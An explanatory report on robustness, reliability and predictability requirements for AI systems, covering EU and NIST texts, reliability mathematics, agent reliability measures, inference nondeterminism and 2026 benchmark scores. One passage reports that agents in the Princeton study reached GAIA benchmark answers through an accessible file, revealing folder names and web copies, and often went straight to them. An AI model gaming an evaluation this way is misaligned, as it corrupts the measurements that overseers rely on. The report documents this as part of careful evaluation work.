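# Technical robustness and safety in AI systems: predictability, reliability and the use of proven techniques

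## What does the requirement ask for, and who imposes it?

Ethics guidelines and laws commonly require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be technically robust and safe. Roughly, this means that a system should do what its makers and users expect, keep doing so when conditions get worse, and cause little damage when it fails. The European Union requires this by law for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, the nearest federal counterpart is voluntary guidance. Developers often try to meet the requirement by building on techniques and software with a long history of use, reasoning that what has worked for years elsewhere will also work in their system. Whether it does depends a great deal on how similar the earlier uses are to the new one.

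### Some terms, and a car park

A car park might have a barrier that opens automatically for permit holders. A camera photographs each number plate, software reads the characters, a program looks them up in the list of permits, and a motor lifts the bar. If the barrier stays down, the driver presses a button and talks to an attendant.

The *model* is the part that learned from data. Here, it is the software that turns a picture into characters, trained on thousands of photographs of plates. The *system* is everything that has to work before the car gets in, including the lamp above the camera, the permit list and the motor. Even if the model reads every plate correctly, the system can fail to let a driver in because somebody mistyped the permit number.

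A *fault* is a defect in the system. For example, the model may confuse two letters in a foreign typeface because its training photographs included hardly any foreign plates. A *failure* is an event in which the system does not do what it should, as when a permit holder arrives in a foreign car and the bar stays down. The fault may exist for years without causing a failure if no such car turns up.

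Whether one occurs depends on the *operating conditions*, meaning the inputs, users, equipment and surroundings that the system encounters in use, and how often it encounters each. *Reliability* is the probability that the system does what it should for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. *Robustness* is how well the system performs when conditions depart from normal, such as when there is mud on the plate, low sun or a replacement camera. A claim of robustness means little unless someone specifies what should stay stable and against which disturbance, because a barrier that works well in snow may still open for a printed fake. The attendant is the *fallback*, the arrangement that takes over when the automatic part fails.

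### The European guidelines

The requirement owes its present European form to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An independent group of experts, which the Commission had set up in June 2018, wrote them. The group put out a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, on its account, is lawful, ethical and robust, and has to meet seven requirements:

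1. human oversight, and respect for people's own decisions
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and sound handling of data
4. transparency
5. fairness, including accessibility and the avoidance of discrimination
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability

The guidelines divide technical robustness and safety into four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. They describe a reliable system as one that works properly across a range of inputs and situations, but they do not specify how wide that range should be, or how often a system may go wrong and still count as working properly. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions.

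A year later came the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published in July 2020 after a pilot phase that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It turns the seven requirements into questions that an organisation puts to itself. For technical robustness and safety, the questions on reliability and its neighbours come down to these checks:

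- whether the developer has a defined process for monitoring that the system meets its goals, and documents how it tests reliability and reproducibility
- whether particular contexts or conditions affect reproducibility
- whether the training data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment in which the system will run
- whether a duplicate or parallel system, AI-based or conventional, can take over after a fault
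- whether the developer has tested the fallback plans, and has a procedure for results in which the system itself has low confidence
- whether there is a way to tell when the system has changed so much that its robustness and safety need a new review

Several of these questions concern the place where the system will work more than the system in isolation. In a footnote, the experts suggest monitoring quantities specific to the application as well as performance figures, because performance figures are an abstraction from what a system does.

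The list's glossary defines reliability more strictly than the guidelines do. Under its definition, a reliable AI system does what people expect even when given "novel inputs" that were not part of its training or testing. A record of past use cannot show by itself that a system meets this demanding standard, because it covers only inputs the system has already received. Inferring good behaviour on new inputs from that record requires a further argument that the old and new inputs are alike in the ways that matter.

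Neither document is binding. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes the list as a self-assessment tool, does not guarantee that a system which passes is compliant, and notes that the group's views are not an official Commission position.

### From guidelines to law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made the requirement legally binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and applies only to high-risk systems (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Article 55 applies to models rather than systems, and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

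A system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists product safety laws, and a system can qualify if it is a safety component of a product those laws regulate, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. Most AI systems fall under neither annex, and Article 15 would probably not apply to the car park barrier.

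According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. Article 15 mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs and influence later outputs.

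The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give some of the reasoning. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, connects robustness with harmful behaviour that results from the limits of a system or its environment, including "unexpected situations". Its example of a technical solution is a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies appear or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. In the car park, the barrier would stop making automatic decisions in thick fog and call the attendant.

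Neither provision contains the words "reliable" or "predictable", but the duty to perform consistently includes the idea of reliability. A recital in the 2026 law that amended the Act lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Article 15 also contains no numbers. Under its second paragraph, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which suggests that the lawmakers knew there was not yet an agreed way to measure what they were regulating.

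### The dates, and the missing standards

Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the fields under each date. The Omnibus moves machinery to sector law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

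The European Parliament and Council also clarified that if a provider lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, further units of the same design carry no added obligations. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, which gives providers a reason to leave an existing design alone. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption is there to ease the transition, and nobody in the process presented it as evidence that older systems are dependable.

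The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal lists the standard, the law presumes that a product which complies with it satisfies the corresponding legal requirement, and the authorities must show otherwise. This presumption is very useful to a provider who would otherwise have to work out what "appropriate" means. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, with accuracy and robustness as two separate items. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work.

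In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a planned standard, numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". DIN still titles its entry for Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract below is about transparency, and the draft is dated January 2027. Anyone who looks up prEN 18229-2 for guidance on robustness will therefore find a document about transparency instead.

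The relevant standards are at an early stage. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy draft as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance that is "not specific to any particular sector". Such a standard can guide a provider in specifying and testing accuracy, but it can hardly set a limit on misread scans for a particular hospital.

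The first legal deadline falls a little under sixteen months after the start of those two projects. The committee presumably has text left over from the old Part 2, and it can use a faster procedure. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that certain drafts could be published without a formal vote after a favourable public enquiry, a step the two bodies call exceptional and temporary. The quality management standard, EN 18286, has already been published, according to Portail Qualité. A published standard brings the legal presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act.

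### The American wording

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers many of the same topics under "valid and reliable", the first of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and the one NIST treats as the base for the others. NIST takes its definitions of validation and reliability from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

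The NIST framework is voluntary and, like Article 15, sets no threshold. Its definitions are better, though. "Works properly in a range of situations" doesn't specify which situations. Under NIST's wording, anyone who claims that a system is reliable has to name the period and the conditions, and anyone who claims that it is valid has to name the use.

### Do the texts ask for proven techniques?

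The technical robustness and safety section of the 2020 list has no question about whether a developer used an established method or a product with a long service record. The closest questions are in other sections, where the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the developer follows "widely adopted protocols" for managing data and whether the developer's definition of fairness is commonly used. Article 15 and Recital 75 of the EU AI Act contain no similar wording.

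The Act comes closest to requiring proven techniques in *Recital 74* (in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition), under which high-risk systems should perform at a level that suits their intended purpose and matches "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8 repeats the phrase in the binding part of the law. The phrase refers to what the field accepts now, although a developer could try to read it as an endorsement of proven techniques, since experts seldom acknowledge a method that nobody has used. A new technique can enter the state of the art within a year or two if the evidence for it is good, and a safer alternative can displace one that has been used for decades.

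Developers introduce proven techniques as a way to comply. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, for example, maps common software practices to paragraphs of Article 15. It matches the duty of consistent performance with containers, which are sealed packages that hold a program together with everything it needs, so that it runs in the same environment on every machine. Containers are a mature technology and remove one source of inconsistency, but they don't affect whether the model inside gives the right answer.

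Safety standards in some industries set formal conditions under which past operation counts as evidence, but the general texts on AI leave this open to argument. A record of past use can be weak evidence because Recital 74 and the NIST framework both tie performance to the intended use, which may differ from earlier uses. Suppose the barrier company's system has opened correctly two million times, all at inland office parks, and the company now bids for a ferry terminal where half the cars are foreign. The record shows how the system performs at office parks, but its relevance to the terminal depends on how similar the two places are and how much the company has to change the system before it will work there.

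## What do "predictable" and "reliable" mean, and how are they measured?

The barrier company needs a number, and the conditions under which that number holds, to say what two million correct openings at office parks are evidence of. Engineers have long had ways to produce such a number for reliability. Predictability is harder to measure because it depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict.

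### Reliability as a probability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service". The paper belongs to dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computing system. Because every real system contains faults, the paper treats reliability as a matter of degree and expresses it as a probability.

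They place the *error*, a wrong state inside the system, between the fault and the failure. When the barrier's model misreads a foreign plate, the wrong string of characters is an error. It becomes a failure only if it affects the driver. If the lookup program tolerates one wrong character, the bar still goes up and no failure occurs.

For a system that runs all the time, the usual quantity is R(t), the probability that it gets through a period of length t without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, then

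R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the institute's engineering statistics handbook, works with a rate of 0.01 failures per hour. The mean time to failure is then 100 hours, which sounds like a promise that the system will last 100 hours. It probably won't. R(100) is e^(−1), or about 37%, and half of all such systems fail within the first 69 hours.

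The formula assumes that a working system is no more likely to fail in its thousandth hour than in its first. According to NIST, this assumption suits the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Software has no parts to wear out, but an update can introduce new faults, and new kinds of input can trigger existing ones. A constant failure rate is therefore plausible only while the software and its use stay much the same.

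A reactor protection system may sit idle for months and then have to work at once. A useful measure of its reliability is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. *Modelling software design diversity* gives one requirement per hour and one per demand: 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for the most critical functions of an airliner, and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Comparing the two requires knowing how often the reactor needs the software to act. At one demand a year, 10⁻⁴ means one expected failure in 10,000 years.

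Calculating a probability of failure on demand requires an *operational profile*, which lists the possible demands and the frequency of each, and a rule for deciding which responses count as failures. The probability is the combined frequency of the demands that end in failure. Suppose the barrier fails for 0.1% of domestic plates and 4% of foreign ones. At an office park where 2% of the cars are foreign, it fails for about one car in 560. With the same software, it fails for about one in 49 at the ferry terminal, where half the cars are foreign.

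*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that this measure applies to the next random demand, not to a period of time. The office park's barrier works for 99.8% of cars. If 500 cars arrive in a day and failures are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is only about 37%.

Such numbers may be hard to calculate for an AI agent, a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical definition transfers directly. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed operational profile. The software and data around it also keep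 changing.

These difficulties are real, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that reliability engineers already have methods for several of them, including uncertain profiles and runs that influence one another. The disagreement also shrinks when the question is about a particular user. An agent sold to everyone has no single operational profile, but a bank that uses it for card disputes can record its own disputes and decide what counts as a failure. It is then reasonable to ask for a reliability figure for the bank's use, even if it is not reasonable to ask for one for the product as a whole.

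### Predictable to whom?

Practitioners often use "predictability" to describe a system's behaviour itself. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One, an architect of defence surveillance systems, wanted small changes in the input to produce only small changes in the output. He also said that people would stop using a system if it produced completely different answers to the same question.

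*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) focuses instead on predicting *validity*, meaning whether a result is correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. For example, someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope to be surprised by the text, but would still like to know beforehand whether it will be any good.

The main illustration is six self-driving cars, A to F, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy the weather is, and that of cars C and D on both. No simple rule captures when cars E and F succeed or fail. A passenger who knows the route can make a sensible decision about car A, but has only the average to go on for car E.

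To turn this into a measure, Zhou and colleagues fix a family F of permitted predictors, for example all simple formulas that use one feature of the journey. The system's unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any of them can achieve. In its simplest form:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of success, v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, S is a penalty such as the squared difference between p̂ and v, and E is the average over cases. Q depends on the family as well as on the system. For example, car C is hard to predict when the shape of the road is the only feature, but becomes easy to predict when fog is added.

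Even the best predictor can leave some uncertainty. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7 on every toss, and the average squared penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system with a low Q can still be a bad one, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Simple behaviour does not guarantee a low Q. A program that gives every photograph the same label behaves simply, but predicting when that label is right requires solving the original classification problem.

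People, the AI system itself or a separate program can predict whether the system will succeed at a task. People have a fair sense of which questions are hard, and language models do fail more often on those, but Zhou and colleagues report that people make poor use of that sense when they try to spot errors. The system can estimate its own chance of success, but it usually has to attempt the task first. The separate program, called an *assessor*, is trained on records of past successes and failures. In an experiment with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, researchers used an assessor to reject requests with an estimated chance of success below 1% before running GPT-3 on them. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

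A good predictor also lets people define a *validity envelope*, the set of conditions in which they can expect good results. A system that performs poorly in fog may still be useful if somebody can reliably tell when fog is coming. The AI Act uses much the same idea in its example of a mechanism that interrupts a system when it leaves predetermined boundaries.

### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that researchers could compute for any agent. They looked at what worries safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries, and grouped these concerns under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They call the whole group "reliability", a broader meaning than the probability defined above. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

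*Outcome consistency* is about whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. The researchers run each task several times, five in their own experiments, and note the share p of successful runs. The score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success is a coin toss. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 and so does an agent that always fails at it, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

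An earlier preprint contained an error in this calculation, which Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting. The March 2026 version of Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page about the same project, still has an older formula that divides by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25. With that formula, any disagreement among the runs gives a score of 0, so four successes in five score the same as three in five. Anyone comparing consistency scores from different dates should check which formula produced them.

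The other consistency measures concern how an agent gets to its result. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. A third measures how much the cost varies, since an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text in which language models read and write) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless despite scoring very well on these measures.

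The *robustness* measures all divide the success rate under some disturbance by the normal success rate and cap the result at 1. Rabanser and colleagues use three disturbances: they make tools fail or time out, change the environment in harmless ways such as a new date format, and reword the instructions without changing the meaning. The ratio is easy to understand, but it hides changes that cancel out. If a rewording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the ratio is still 1, even though the outcomes of twenty tasks changed.

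To measure *predictability*, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. They then compare this confidence, c, with the outcome, y (1 for success, 0 for failure), in three ways.

- Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|. One sorts the N tasks into bins by stated confidence, ten bins in Princeton's version. For each bin b, which holds n_b tasks, one takes the gap between the success rate ȳ_b and the average confidence c̄_b. The error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more. If an agent claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time, the gap in that bin is 35 percentage points.
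- Discrimination = the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- Brier score = the average of (c − y)². This is the same squared penalty as in the coin example, and it punishes both bad calibration and bad discrimination. An agent gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

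Lower values are better for calibration error and the Brier score, so Rabanser and colleagues subtract each from 1 to make higher values better, as they are for the other metrics.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a user choose which results to check. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them has no calibration error, but its confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures. All of these scores are also limited because the agent states its confidence at the end of the task, when a user can still hold back a draft report but cannot prevent the agent from deleting files.

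Rabanser and colleagues define *safety* narrowly, by how often an agent breaks a set rule, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are. They rate the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the combined score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity and subtract the result from 1. An agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with violations of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks, though most people would much prefer the first. Partly for this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall average and treat it as a separate constraint.

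None of the twelve measures is a success rate. An agent that fails at everything and admits its failures would do well on several of them, so they are informative only when read alongside the success rate.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

A manager of airline crew-planning software told Bosch and colleagues about the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody knows which are wrong. How serious this is depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks and runs. For example, Agent A might always solve 80 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 20, while Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on each run.

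| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that all five runs of a random task succeed | 80% | 33% |
| Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| Lowest possible Brier score | 0 | 0.16 |

Agent A's consistency is 1 because p is always either 1 or 0. For Agent B it is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. (These are true values. With only five runs per task, chance agreement would lift Agent B's measured consistency to about 0.49 on average.)

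For most purposes Agent A is easier to rely on. A user can try each task once to learn which 20 it fails, then give those to a person and the rest to the agent. A developer can also reproduce each failure and look for its cause. Agent B's success at a task yesterday doesn't help predict whether it will succeed today. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, shown in the last row of the table, a predictor with the list of failed tasks can forecast Agent A's results perfectly, while no predictor can do better for Agent B than to assign every attempt an 80% chance of success.

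But Agent A's advantage depends on somebody having the list. On a task that nobody has tried, its chance of success is also 80%. Agent B is also much more likely to succeed on a second attempt after failing the first. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *solid* faults, which an engineer can reproduce, from *elusive* ones, which come and go, and they note that repeating a computation can overcome elusive faults but not solid ones. When answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, as with some programming tasks, five tries with Agent B are better than any number with Agent A. This doesn't hold for tasks like issuing a refund, where a failed attempt can do harm.

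Measuring outcome consistency becomes less useful as AI improves, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but consider it irrelevant to present ones. They understate the point, because it also applies to agents that are nearly perfect. With an average success rate of 80%, consistency can be as low as 0.36, but with 99% it cannot fall below 0.96, so measuring it adds little. It still matters which 1% of tasks fail and how much damage those failures do.

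### Deterministic systems can still surprise

A deterministic system gives identical outputs for identical inputs, but it isn't necessarily predictable. The barrier's model may return the same characters every time it receives the same photograph, and still read an 8 as a B when a speck of dirt lands on the plate. A random process, on the other hand, can have a very well-known rate. NIST mentions the ticks of a Geiger counter. Nobody can predict when the next tick will come, but a physicist can predict quite accurately how many will come in an hour. A rule that requires deterministic models, as one for drug manufacturing does, therefore ensures repeatability and little else. Repeatability is still useful because it lets a developer reproduce a failure and an auditor check a result.

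A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should lead to the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

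The trouble begins when computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, which means the order of addition can affect the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the engineer Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

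Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations that generate text rarely depend on which of the thousands of parallel processes on a chip finishes first. The same multiplication of two large tables of numbers, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result each time. These findings mostly rule out the explanation many engineers had given for why the order varied, which was that the processes finish at unpredictable moments.

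The variation comes from other users' requests, which a server processes together in a *batch* to make good use of its chips. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide up long sums differently for large and small batches, so one user's request can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for everyone else in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how they can swap two candidates that are almost equally probable. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the text can then diverge.

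Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both answers are correct, but on another question one of the two could be false.

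To fix this, the lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the kernels and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

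This fixes the problem only for one model, on one type of chip, with one version of the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of chips use different kernels and round differently internally, partly in ways the manufacturer does not document. *DiFR* (2025) says exact repetition is hard to rely on partly because commercial services often mix several types of chip and versions of the software. Customers usually cannot choose which machine processes their requests, and for many models that reason at length before answering, they cannot set the temperature either.

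Exact repetition would also leave the success rate unchanged. SGLang can now repeat even random choices by giving each request a fixed seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. If Agent B ran that way, each task would get the same draw every time, so about 80 tasks would always succeed and about 20 would always fail. Outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1, and Agent B's results would look just like Agent A's. But rewording a request would in effect give it a new draw, so a list of the tasks Agent B can solve would hold only for requests repeated word for word.

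## How predictable and reliable are deployed AI systems today?

The best AI agents now complete about 80% of the tasks in two common tests. They are worse at getting the same result every time, and some can hardly distinguish their successes from their failures. People who use AI seem to notice these problems, since Rabanser and colleagues report that unreliability was the most common concern in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people.

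### Fifteen models, two tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied their twelve measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, with tools, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, open files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and then changes bookings or pays refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Excluding those tasks mattered most for measuring predictability, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

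To measure robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five rewordings of each instruction, and they made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. They used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

Before publishing the final version, the researchers found that agents could access the answers to the GAIA benchmark. A file with the answers was in a directory the agents could open, some folder names revealed which test it was, and copies of the answers were on the web. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to one of the web copies. The researchers closed all three routes, so the final GAIA figures are more trustworthy than those in the preprint.

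### The scores

In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* showed the following results for the 15 agents, averaged over both tests. The agents with the lowest and highest scores can differ from row to row.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability score | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
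| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Same cost | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Success kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Success kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Success kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Reliability in the classical sense is the success rate, which has risen a great deal on these two tests. But Rabanser and colleagues find only small improvements in the overall score over 24 months.

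The six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest overall reliability scores, and the correlation between success rate and overall score across all 15 agents is about 0.92. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they designed the measures so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them. This is not quite right for predictability, which they measure with the Brier score, because an agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score equal to its success rate. Predictability also accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in overall score between the agents at the top and bottom of the ranking. The overall score therefore partly measures accuracy, and the separate measures are more informative.

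The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, has a calibration of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination of 0.54. An agent with the same success rate that claimed certainty on every task would have scored 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50, so this agent's confidence is almost no help in deciding which of its answers to check. It would have got a better Brier score, 0.84, by reporting 80% confidence every time. Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

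A hypothetical agent that had an even chance of success on a fifth of its tasks, and always got the same result on each of the others, would score about 0.84 for outcome consistency over five runs, close to the best scores in the table. (The essay's range of 30% to 75% comes from the preprint's faulty formula.) Agents choose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varies more. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always use the same one.

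When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate, usually by trying again or finding another way. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates more. The agent with the 80.0% success rate kept 90% of it, or about 72%. This is a problem for companies that serve the public, because they can repair their tools but cannot control how customers phrase their requests.

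Recent models break far fewer rules, and most violations are of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common kind.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each test. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the agents seem more consistent than they are in normal use. Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 attempts, far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

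The figures also describe models from the first half of 2026. The newest in Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 or the models that followed in the autumn. The tracker's latest additions were all noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Would better models solve the problem?

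Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency and calibration will still need to be measured separately as models improve. A perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they think agents will probably stay well short of perfect scores because harder tests will keep appearing.

This reply is weak because the card disputes a bank's agent handles do not get harder when researchers publish a harder test. If the agent handles 99.99% of the bank's own cases correctly, the bank can probably stop worrying about how the remaining failures are distributed, provided none is very expensive.

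The disagreement is mostly about how high the success rate has to be and how soon agents will reach it. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Going from 80% to 99.9% means cutting the number of failures by a factor of 200. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, because a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. But they don't trust this extrapolation, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%.

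Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, by contrast attribute the growing length of the tasks that models can complete primarily to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is plausible, because an agent can hardly get better at long tasks without making fewer mistakes per step that it cannot repair. If a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step, it finishes the task 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, it finishes 61% of the time.

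Both accounts can be true. METR's researchers mean that agents complete more steps without a fatal error, while the Princeton team mostly asks what the remaining failures are like. Agents have improved quickly in the first respect.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It gives an AI agent many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The *50% time horizon* and *80% time horizon* are the task lengths at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, neither measures how long an agent can work alone.

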